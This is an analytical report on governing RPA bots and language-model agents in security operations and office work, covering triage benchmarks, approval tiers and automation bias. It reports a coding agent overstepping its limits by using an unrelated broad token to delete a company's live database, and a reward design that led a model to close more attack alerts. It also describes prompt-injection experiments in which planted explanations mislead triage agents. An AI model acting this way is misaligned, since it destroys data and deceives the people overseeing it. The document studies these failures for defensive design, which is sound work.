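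These answers are opinions, and the sample was narrow. About 65% of the interviewees were developers, 87% had worked with RPA for five years or less, and 29% had worked on no RPA processes at all. Several questions were also leading, such as whether preparing employees is important for reducing compliance risks, so unanimous agreement is not very informative.

The main example in the study is Nordea, a Nordic bank with a federated arrangement in which a central team handles strategy, suppliers and compliance policy, and business units find and automate their own processes. Cascais Brás and colleagues credit this with easing bottlenecks while keeping common policies and logs. Nordea reports efficiency gains and cost savings. The study cannot show that the arrangement made the bots more reliable, because it gives no error rates from before and after the change or from a comparable bank with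 a different arrangement.

GSA's experience suggests that central approval is not enough. The agency had a common policy and required a security review before any bot went into use, but most of the failures inspectors found came later, in monitoring, periodic review and retirement. A central team that concentrates on approvals can therefore delay every new bot and still miss the ones that go wrong afterwards.

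Some controls, including the register, bot accounts, log storage and the removal of access, work better centrally and need not cause much delay. A single team can close every account connected with a retired bot on the same day, while a department may not know about many of them. Departments are better placed to choose which tasks to automate and to recognise a wrong result, because they know the work.

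Delay is hardest to avoid at the approval stage, so it makes sense to require more approvals for bots that could do more harm. GSA uses a questionnaire to do this. If a team answers "no" to every risk question, one security officer can approve the bot. Otherwise, a more senior security manager and the owners of every system the bot will use must also agree. This gives a team in a hurry a reason to answer "no", although the security officer helps to decide which category applies and watches the recording of the bot.

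The federal guide instead ties controls largely to the size of the whole programme, measured by the number of bots and the hours they save. Size is a poor measure of risk, because an agency with four bots that issue payments would count as a beginner and face lighter controls than one with 25 bots that format reports. The guide also relies on estimates of hours saved, which proved unreliable at GSA.

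The available evidence does not settle whether central control reduces failures. An organisation could test this if some of its departments build their own bots and others go through a central team. For each bot, it would record the number of wrong records per 10,000, from a sample checked by hand, and the number of days between the first request and live use. A year of these figures would show whether central control reduces errors and how much delay it adds.

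## Language-model agents in security and office automation

An ordinary bot sends anything its rules don't cover to an exception queue. If a supplier emails to say that invoice 114 replaces invoice 109, and no rule mentions replacements, both invoices wait for a clerk. Even if its designer did not foresee such a case, a language-model agent can read the email, look up both invoices, find that the company has not yet paid invoice 109, and propose cancelling it.

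The same freedom makes the agent harder to test. A playbook with ten yes-or-no conditions has at most 1,024 routes (2¹⁰), and engineers can test the ones that matter. An agent that makes five calls, each to one of five tools, can do so in 3,125 different sequences (5⁵). It also decides what to put in each call, such as which account to look up or which machine to isolate, so engineers cannot list everything it might do. Canale found that Gemini 4 could vary its answers even at the setting meant to make them repeatable, so an agent that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

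*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) distinguishes agentic workflows, in which people set the order of the steps and a model carries out some of them, from agentic systems, in which the model chooses the order. Most of the business deployments it examined were workflows, and it recommends using the least autonomy that reliably does the job.

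### One alert, from evidence to response

Suppose a company's web server returns a burst of errors to a single internet address, and a detection rule raises an alert. The agent starts with only that alert, but it can search the company's SIEM (security information and event management system), a database that collects logs and alerts from many machines. The agent's tools in this example are those of ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues built to imitate an analyst's first look at an alert (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026).

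The agent might first look up other alerts from the same server in the same hour, then search for the address in the records of other machines. Each result affects the next query. If the address requested hundreds of pages that don't exist, somebody is probably guessing the names of hidden pages, and the agent should check whether any guess succeeded. If the address belongs to the company's own monitoring tool, the agent should instead check whether someone recently changed the tool's settings.

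The agent then either dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst, and gives its reasons. A wrong escalation takes up some of an analyst's time, but a wrong dismissal can be much worse because the alert may never be reviewed again.

ALERT-BENCH stops there, but a commercial agent can also recommend a response, such as blocking the address, or start one itself. SC Media describes Google's agents as cutting an investigation from half an hour to a minute. This promotional figure measures how quickly the agents reach a verdict, not how often they are right.

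### Two ways to limit the response

SentinelOne and Critical Start both sell agents that investigate alerts, but they give the model different amounts of control over what happens next.

SentinelOne lets customers choose how much its agent, Purple AI, may do without human approval. Techzine's *SentinelOne launches Purple AI Agentic Investigation for customers* explains that a verdict from the agent can trigger an action or only send the analyst a recommendation. Analysts can check the chain of evidence behind the verdict. In August 2026 the company announced that Purple AI could also choose the next step in a response based on its investigation's findings. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* reports that customers decide in advance where the agent may act alone and where it must stop for a person's approval. The actions can come from a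 library of blocks that the customer's team has already built and checked.

SentinelOne says that Purple AI carries out more than 8,500 critical investigations a day and covers nearly three times as many alerts as analysts cover manually. These figures do not show how many of its verdicts were correct.

Critical Start, which monitors its customers' systems, separates the model's reasoning from the code that acts. One of its ten agents investigates an alert and another looks for related ones. An analyst must approve before the investigation can widen. The response agent then runs fixed code to isolate a machine, disable an account, kill a process or open a ticket, according to Critical Start's *SOC AI*. The customer's staff must authorise sensitive actions first. If no suitable automation exists, the agent can propose one, but a person must validate it before it runs, according to Critical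 Start's *AI Belongs in the SOC. The Shortcut Doesn't*.

The company says this removes any risk of "AI plan drift", meaning that the agent cannot depart from an approved response. Fixed code does prevent the agent from inventing a new kind of action, but it will still isolate whichever machine the agent names. In a simulated incident in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the lead agent contained one gateway while an analyst agent found that the attack was on another. The analyst agent objected and cited the evidence, but the lead refused to change the target, and the final record still named the wrong machine. A human approver could catch such a mistake, but only by checking the evidence as well as the proposed action.

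Another of Critical Start's agents proposes changes to the other agents' instructions, as Help Net Security's *Critical Start expands MDR capabilities with multi-agent AI system* reports. A changed instruction can affect every later alert, so it needs a staged release as much as a new detection rule does.

Sophos uses a third approach for some cases. Aaron Bugal, a security executive at the company, told PCQuest that some protective measures, such as preventing a user from opening new sessions, can begin before the investigation ends. This is a sensible use of a mild action because the user keeps any existing sessions and staff can lift the restriction. Bugal also said that autonomous functions close more than half of the cases in the company's monitoring service. This is again a vendor's figure with no error rate.

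### Agents beside office bots

RPA suppliers also still use fixed code to carry out much of the work. UiPath's *How developers can harness the best of RPA and agentic AI* describes agents that call bots and APIs as tools instead of operating business systems directly. An agent can run the whole process and decide which bots to call, or a fixed workflow can run the process and call an agent only at steps that need judgement.

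In the second arrangement, a bot might collect the supplier's email about the replacement invoice and pass it to an agent, which decides whether the message is a replacement, a dispute or a reminder. The workflow then sends the message down the matching branch, where an ordinary bot finds the invoices and makes the change. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) gives similar examples from established RPA platforms, whose agents draft replies to customers, summarise messages and route them to the right member of staff.

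UiPath recommends keeping high-volume routine work, such as reading an invoice, validating it and entering it in the accounts, in fixed workflows. It also recommends them where regulation is strict or where identical inputs must always produce identical outputs. UiPath's chief executive, Daniel Dines, says in VentureBeat's *UiPath's new orchestrator guides AI agents to follow your enterprise's rules* that companies cannot run language models directly in an autonomous way because the models are non-deterministic. In April 2026, UiPath's rival SS&C Blue Prism launched WorkHQ, which, according to Business Wire, retains fixed automation "where control is essential".

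A bot will carry out an agent's mistakes, so UiPath goes too far when it says that separating agents from bots is what makes the combination safe. If the agent confuses invoice 114 with invoice 109, for example, the bot will cancel the wrong one. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), which studies workflows built with the automation tool n8n, warns that a model's step can run without an error and still pass a wrong or incomplete value to the next step. Designers can add a human review, a branch for doubtful answers, or format checks, which would catch a missing amount but not a wrong one.

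### How accurate are agents at triage?

Test results depend heavily on whether the agent has to find the evidence itself. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave models each alert and a recording of the relevant network traffic. Half of the 100 alerts in the first set were attacks. GPT-5 classified 98 of the 100 correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96. On a second set of 35 alerts, Claude got 31 right.

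Agents did much worse in ALERT-BENCH, where they had to search for the evidence. Tsegai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks, using each of five common agent designs. Depending on the design, the agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made at most three searches before deciding, missed the fewest.

A common mistake was to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. One design, which chose each search after reading the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Asking the model to review its own work increased the number of errors. In one design the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79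 right ones wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

The researchers then built AIDA to address these failures. One agent directs the search for evidence and reaches a verdict. A second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A third makes the final decision and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, slightly more than the 18.0% that were attacks.

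This is a big improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules, both for web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Simply escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have known in advance that this would work, and real web servers also produce such errors for innocent reasons. The researchers also designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. The five original designs might do better with a newer model than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025.

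Canale tested newer models in his simulated company. A language model that filtered the detectors' alerts closed about 90% of the false alarms. It also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detectors had found, with Gemini 4 at the low end and a smaller Gemini model at the high end.

He got much better results by deciding beforehand which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts. The model could close the rest only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulations, the first rule sent analysts 102 of the 127 detected attacks. Gemini 4 handled the other 25 and missed none, while false alarms fell from 17.8 a day to 5.8. In three new simulations, it missed four attacks.

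Much of the gain came from an earlier stage, which linked related accounts and machines so that most attacks set off several alerts. The model could then close one alert by mistake without missing the attack.

The limit on confidence was less dependable. Canale also trained a small model on past alerts. Every training example gave a confidence of 0.9, so the model reported 0.9 on every answer and the limit never stopped it. One version missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict.

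He tried to improve the small model with reinforcement learning. The main part of the reward gave it 1 point for closing a false alarm, took away 1 for closing an attack, and gave 0.5 for sending an attack to review. Sending a false alarm to review earned nothing. For an alert with probability *p* of being an attack, the average rewards are:

closing = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

reviewing = 0.5p

The expected reward is higher for closing an alert whenever *p*, the probability that it is an attack, is below 0.4. A model that learned this perfectly would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, which no security team would want. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of unseen types. Afterwards it closed between 43% and 86% of them, depending on the run. Canale considers the reward a likely explanation for the increase but did not test this directly.

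### When agents act on their verdicts

Choosing a response adds another chance of error. The four models Barnes tested often took containment action against uninvolved machines and accounts as well as the real threat. They had looked at trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. GPT-5.2 typically acted at the fourth of 15 steps and contained something in every incident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5% of incidents and made fewer mistakes, but it waited until about the eleventh step, which gave the attacker more time.

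Canale's simulation shows a similar trade-off with human review. When software acted on the model's verdicts, it contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, and people had to review six cases a day. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks, but reviews rose to 76 a day and the median time to 28.7 minutes, about as long as the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data took to reach a second machine.

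Office agents have improved greatly since 2024. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested models on 690 tasks in a simulated workplace with email, a calendar, customer records, a project board and website statistics. The benchmark grades the final state of the records, so an agent can correct mistakes before it finishes. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4, completed 43% of tasks and did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26%. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% and did something harmful in 1.9%.

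Corrections to the test explain only part of the rise. When Styles and Miller ran GPT-4 on both the original and corrected versions, its score rose from 49% to 57%. Newer models may also have seen the answers in training, since the tasks have been public since 2024.

In the paper's own results, Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 tasks, and about 13 of those failures did harm, even though the paper concludes that the strongest agents now fail "almost entirely in harmless ways". An office that gave such an agent 1,000 similar tasks a day would have to find and repair about 19 harmful mistakes a day. Some models made errors that a careful clerk would avoid. For example, a search tool returned at most five results, and models that received five sometimes assumed there were no more.

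A scripted bot may still be the better choice for a task that never changes, as it was in the comparison by Schulz and colleagues. Their agent also depended on an outside model service whose daily quotas limited the test to 16 patients a day. A hospital with a long list of patients would have had to pay for more capacity or wait.

### Text written to mislead an agent

Agents have to read text that outsiders wrote. An attacker chooses the names of malicious files and the wording of emails, and both can end up in the logs a SOC agent searches. An office agent reads invoices and messages from people the company may not know. The model receives both this material and its operator's instructions as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Writing text to exploit this weakness is called prompt injection.

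Blunt commands seldom work on recent models. Phrases that Canale planted to tell the model to classify an attack as harmless made the smaller Gemini model close one case and Gemini 4 none. Plausible explanations worked better, such as a claim that a suspicious program belonged to approved maintenance. Canale let a simulated attacker rewrite its explanation after each verdict. Excluding attacks that the models closed even without planted text, the smaller model closed 22% at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 17% at the first attempt and no more in the next three. In Barnes's tests, crude commands succeeded in at most 7% of incidents, but text that fitted the situation misled each model in 15% to 25%.

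Telling the model to treat everything it reads as data, as Canale did, does not solve this, because the model must still judge whether an explanation in that data is true. It can judge better by checking a record that the attacker cannot edit, such as the company's list of planned changes. If an explanation mentions approved maintenance but the list shows none, the model should disregard the explanation.

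Designers can also limit what a deceived model can do. With Canale's fixed policy, attack success rates fell from 56% to 30% for the smaller model and from 17% to 8% for Gemini 4. In his complete system, the attacker twice persuaded Gemini 4 to close an alert, but each attack had set off another alert that the attacker could not influence, so analysts still learned of the attack. That test covered only seven attacks. Least privilege limits office agents in the same way, because a fraudulent email cannot make an agent redirect a payment if the agent's account has no permission to change bank details.

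### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An agent with too much access can do serious damage even without an attacker. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental firms. The agent held a kind of permission that defence tools and RPA bots also use, though it was neither.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which required an access token, a string of characters that authorises requests. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access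 to everything in the company's account at Railway, which hosted the database. A single request deleted the live data in nine seconds, along with the backups that PocketOS could see, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

Both Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent written instructions against this sort of thing. The rule the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. The agent had deleted a storage volume through Railway, not git, so the rule did not strictly cover the deletion. Better wording might have helped, but only if the model obeyed it. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Guillaume Ross, a security adviser quoted in IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), points out that telling an employee never to do something does not ensure that it never happens either.

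Much of the coverage focused on the agent's apology, which listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats the apology as a confession, but a model writes such an explanation afterwards, when asked, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The request that reached Railway, which contained a valid token and an order to delete, is better evidence.

Railway had a safeguard that would have made the mistake easy to undo. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the company's website held deletions for 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the design made the broadest one the easiest to create. With a token restricted to the test environment, the agent could not have accessed the live database, whatever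 it decided.

Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours. Customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by the following Monday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway kept separate disaster backups that customers could not see. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

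A permission check blocks a forbidden request whether the model misread a log, acted on a false email or failed to follow its instructions. It would also block the same request if a bug in an ordinary script caused it. But it does not assess whether a permitted action is wise. A security operations centre (SOC) agent needs permission to isolate machines, and delaying isolation by 48 hours would defeat the purpose. The software that carries out the agent's requests can limit such actions with the same protected-asset lists, rate limits and expiry times as other automatic containment.

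## When a person should approve, watch or stay out

Even with such limits, an organisation still has to decide which of the permitted actions need a person's approval first. That depends mainly on how much damage an attacker could do while the software waits for a reviewer, and how much disruption a mistaken action would cause before somebody reversed it.

### A rule for acting at once

Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, *D* the damage done while waiting for a reviewer, and *C* the cost of a wrongful action until someone reverses it. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If the software acts at once, it does harm only when the alert is false:

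expected cost of acting at once = (1 − p)C

If it waits, the organisation loses only when the attack is real:

expected cost of waiting = pD

A correct isolation also interrupts somebody's work, but the reviewer would have ordered the same isolation, so that cost falls on both sides and drops out. Acting at once is cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than pD, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + D)

Suppose a real attacker would do €50,000 of damage while the software waits for a person to respond. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs €500 in lost work, so the threshold for isolating it without asking is 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. Wrongly isolating a production server costs €200,000, so the threshold is 200,000 / 250,000, or 80%. If the software is 30% sure of an attack, it should isolate the laptop immediately but ask a person before isolating the server.

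Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a general version of this rule and notes that it can be right to act on a suspicion that is probably false, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use the same formula to decide which alerts an analyst should investigate. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating needlessly, the analyst should investigate any alert with more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of being a real attack.

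Nobody knows *D* precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. If the true damage were half or double the estimate, the laptop's threshold would still be between 0.5% and 2%. The server's threshold would range from 67% to 89%, so *D* is worth estimating more carefully for the server.

*D* also depends on how quickly somebody answers. If an analyst replies within five minutes and the attacker can do only €2,000 of damage in that time, the laptop's threshold rises to 20% and the server's to 99%. If nobody will look until morning and the damage by then would be €800,000, the server's threshold falls to 20%. A sensible policy for the server might therefore be for the system to ask first, but act if nobody has answered after ten minutes.

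Asking also takes up the reviewer's time. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz worked out when a program should act, ask or do nothing, using the example of one that offered to add meetings mentioned in emails to the user's calendar. When the program can ask, there are two thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. In the laptop example, suppose a review costs €30 and an attack that nobody ever stops does a further €500,000 of damage. Asking is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above 30 / 500,000, or 0.006%. A busy SOC cannot review every alert above such a low threshold, and time spent on one alert delays the others, so in practice the lower threshold has to be higher.

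The rule also treats each alert separately. With a threshold of 1%, it would accept the detector described earlier that raised about a hundred false alarms for every ten attacks. Isolating a hundred laptops by mistake each day would cost €50,000, while the correct isolations would prevent almost ten times as much damage. But the help desk could not reconnect a hundred laptops as quickly as one, so *C* would rise. Managers would probably switch the feature off within a week.

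### When the assumptions fail

**If nobody can undo the action**, *C* includes the permanent loss. Suppose the software wipes the laptop instead of isolating it, and the laptop holds the only copy of work worth €20,000. The threshold rises from 1% to about 29%. For a server with €5 million of data and no backup, the threshold is 99%. Isolation stops the attack from spreading just as well as wiping does, and leaves time to check the evidence, so the software should normally take the reversible action and leave the wipe to a person.

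If *p* is badly calibrated, the software will act at the wrong times. *p* is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the alerts scored at 90% are real attacks. Elkan explains that some common classifiers give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but still rank cases in roughly the right order. For these, he recommends finding the cut-off by experiment instead of treating the score as a true probability.

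Even a well-calibrated detector can go wrong when it moves to a network where attacks are rarer than in its training data. Elkan shows how to correct for this if nothing else has changed. In terms of odds, his correction is:

corrected odds = reported odds × (odds of attack on the network / odds of attack in training)

Suppose half the training examples were attacks, but only 1% of the company's alerts are. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Correcting for the lower attack rate multiplies those odds by 1/99, which gives 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. That is still above the laptop's 1% threshold, but far below the server's 80% threshold, which the uncorrected score exceeded. Isolating the server would cost an expected €183,000 or so, compared with about €4,200 for waiting.

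People can also misread confidence scores. In a simulation by Chowdhury and Tanvir, badly presented scores led to many more missed attacks, but this follows largely from their assumption that the simulated analysts investigated only alerts scoring 70% or more. They had designed a study with real analysts but had not yet run it.

**If the reviewer makes mistakes**, waiting becomes less attractive. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, says second-line analysts typically catch 85 to 90% of real attacks and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms when short of time. It attributes these figures only to "SOC operational data", so they are rough. Let *s* be the share of real attacks the reviewer recognises, *q* the share of false alarms the reviewer rejects, and *M* the further damage if the reviewer dismisses a real attack. The threshold becomes:

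p > qC / (qC + D + (1 − s)M)

With *s* at 87.5%, *q* at 75% and *M* at €400,000, the server's threshold falls from 80% to 60%. This assumes that people affected by a wrongful isolation get it reversed, and that nobody reverses a correct one. If the same analyst checks the isolation afterwards and makes the same mistakes, those mistakes cost as much as they would have before it, and the threshold returns to 80%.

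*SIR-Bench* tested an agent that caught 97.1% of attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. By these figures, the agent would miss fewer attacks than a person would, but it would disrupt at least as many legitimate users.

### Four tiers of approval

Few organisations can estimate *p*, *C* and *D* for every alert, but most can sort actions in advance by how easily staff can undo them and by their blast radius.

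| Tier | Which actions belong in it | Defence examples | Bot examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act and log | Easy to undo, and affecting one person or record | Isolate one ordinary laptop | Move a duplicate record to an archive |
| Act with a person watching | Possible to undo, but affecting several people or needing prompt correction | Suspend an employee's account; isolate a dozen laptops | Schedule a routine payment that a clerk can cancel until four o'clock; suspend an unused login |
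| Ask first | Hard to undo, or affecting many people | Isolate a production server; reset every password | Pay a new bank account; permanently delete a batch of records; give someone access to payroll data |
| Never automate | Able to cause a very large permanent loss, or to remove a safeguard | Delete backups; wipe a domain controller | Change a supplier's bank details; erase the bot's own log; widen the bot's own permissions |

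The formula works for payments too, if *p* is the probability that the payment is correct and *D* is the cost of delaying a correct one. For an irreversible €2,000 payment, with a delay costing €5, the bot should pay without approval only if *p* is above 99.75%. If the payment stays on hold until four o'clock and a clerk can cancel it before then, a mistake might cost only €20 to correct, and the threshold falls to 80%. This lower threshold is justified only if the clerk actually checks the payment during the hold. Payroll is harder because late salaries do harm, but if the bot prepares it two days early, waiting for approval does almost no harm.

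Deletions become much safer if the software first moves records to a place where staff can restore them. Removing access can usually sit in a lower tier than granting it, because an administrator can restore access that a bot wrongly removed, but revoking access that it wrongly granted does not recover whatever the person has already copied.

The tier should depend on the total effect of a series of actions. Isolating one laptop belongs in the first tier, but isolating 500 does not, even if the software isolates them one at a time. The second tier also requires someone who can see and reverse what the software does. When no one can, as during SentinelOne's console outage in 2025, the software should wait for approval before taking second-tier actions, or take milder ones instead.

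*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking for forbidden actions first, then for those that need no approval, and sending the rest to a person. An action that nobody has classified then goes to a reviewer instead of running unchecked. According to the paper, very coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

The deletion at PocketOS showed that a written instruction is not enough for the last tier, so the software's account should not have the permission at all. Sasha Slankamenac told IT-Online that where an action needs approval, the workflow itself should not be able to continue without it.

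### What automation leaves to people

These tiers are based on the assumption that a reviewer improves the decision. Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left people to monitor the automation and take over when it failed.

Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine run the plant may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Automation takes over the easy parts of the job, so operators get less practice, yet they still have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running.

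Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge describes operators arriving at the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. An analyst who is phoned at two in the morning and asked to isolate a server can take that time only if the company accepts more damage from the attack.

Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She also finds the job contradictory, because a company installs a computer that can weigh more information, and faster, than a person can, and then asks a person to check that its decisions are correct. That person can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable.

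Much of this applies to security work. If software closes all the simple alerts, junior analysts lose the cases they would have learned from. Bainbridge worried that the automation of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. But the argument about vigilance applies only to a person on the loop, who watches a system that rarely fails. Someone who must approve hundreds of requests a day has plenty to look at, but may start approving them out of habit.

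Bainbridge argued that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, she recommended that operators practise regularly, either on a simulator or by running the process by hand for a short period each shift. She added that the best automated systems, which seldom need a person, may require the most spending on training.

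### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. The best experiment on security staff is Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw an AI agent's verdict and its reasons. Another saw the emails in the order the agent had chosen but did not know about the agent. A control group worked without the agent.

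The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono invented some. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious, both with plausible reasons. The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
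| "Harmless", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", wrong | 46% | 17% |

A wrong "harmless" verdict made analysts almost three times as likely to miss an attack. The order of the emails could explain some of that difference, because analysts who saw the verdicts got the attack email among 19 harmless ones at the end of the queue, while the control group saw the emails in random order.

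For wrong "malicious" verdicts, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp them. But each group had just over 50 people, who each saw one such email, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. These verdicts matter most for containment because they lead to wrongful actions. Analysts who saw them stopped fewer than half, and the control group did little better, so human approval would have let through about half of the mistakes on emails like these.

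The agent still helped analysts find malicious emails faster. If they reviewed only the emails it called malicious, they found between 3.1 and 6.5 times as many per minute as the control group, depending on the agent's accuracy and the share of emails that were malicious. Bono therefore recommends that people stop reviewing "harmless" verdicts, since reviewers mostly agree with those verdicts anyway. But by Microsoft's own measurements, the agent catches about 80% of malicious emails, so about 20 of every 100 malicious emails would receive a "harmless" verdict. Reviewers who saw the verdict would catch about 11 of those 20, and reviewers who did not see it would catch about 17.

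Repeated requests for approval weaken review further. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually have run. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% when the request appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more others. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

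Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's data was at risk. Even so, the size of the gap and the decline over a session are hard to dismiss. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans. They may examine plans more carefully, although many of those rejections were probably requests for a different approach rather than refusals of something dangerous.

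*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on a mode that approved everything. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

Other evidence is more favourable to reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, and several of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Bono's result does not have this weakness, because his subjects were professionals doing a familiar task for performance pay.

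Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the West Point military academy to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them advice that was sometimes wrong. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI system's advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The researchers suggest that military education helps, but a simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice round, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is about what guessing would produce.

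Human review can improve the average result while still letting through many of the errors it is meant to catch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. But when their first answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own answer only 64.6% of the time.

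Accurate software does not remove automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This makes it harder to interpret reports that SOC analysts are coming to trust their tools more. Mohsin and colleagues describe analysts who at first checked every suggestion from an AI assistant and later stepped in only when necessary. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers built an assistant during more than a year of fieldwork in a SOC, and analysts reused its output in over 90% of cases. The output may have been good, but automation bias would also produce a high rate of reuse.

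Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They feared that colleagues would rely on the models too much and miss real attacks, whereas the usual complaint in SOCs is about false positives. They also expected competitive pressure to leave them little choice but to adopt the models.

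### How to make an approval more than a click

The design of a request affects how well people review it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. For the same reason, it is a mistake to design software that lets a reviewer approve an isolation with one click but requires a written explanation to refuse it.

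*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four ways of explaining an AI recommendation on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. They judged 65% of alerts correctly when they saw only a confidence score, 71% with a short written reason, and 78% when they could see which change in the evidence would alter the recommendation. A confidence score with an optional written reason did best, at 82%. Novices tended to accept fluent written reasons uncritically. Each participant judged only four alerts per style, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

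A request to isolate a server should at least list the services that will stop, the evidence for isolating it and the steps to undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an action is recoverable. It also warns that a long record of approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust, so managers should not treat it as proof that the software should be given more freedom.

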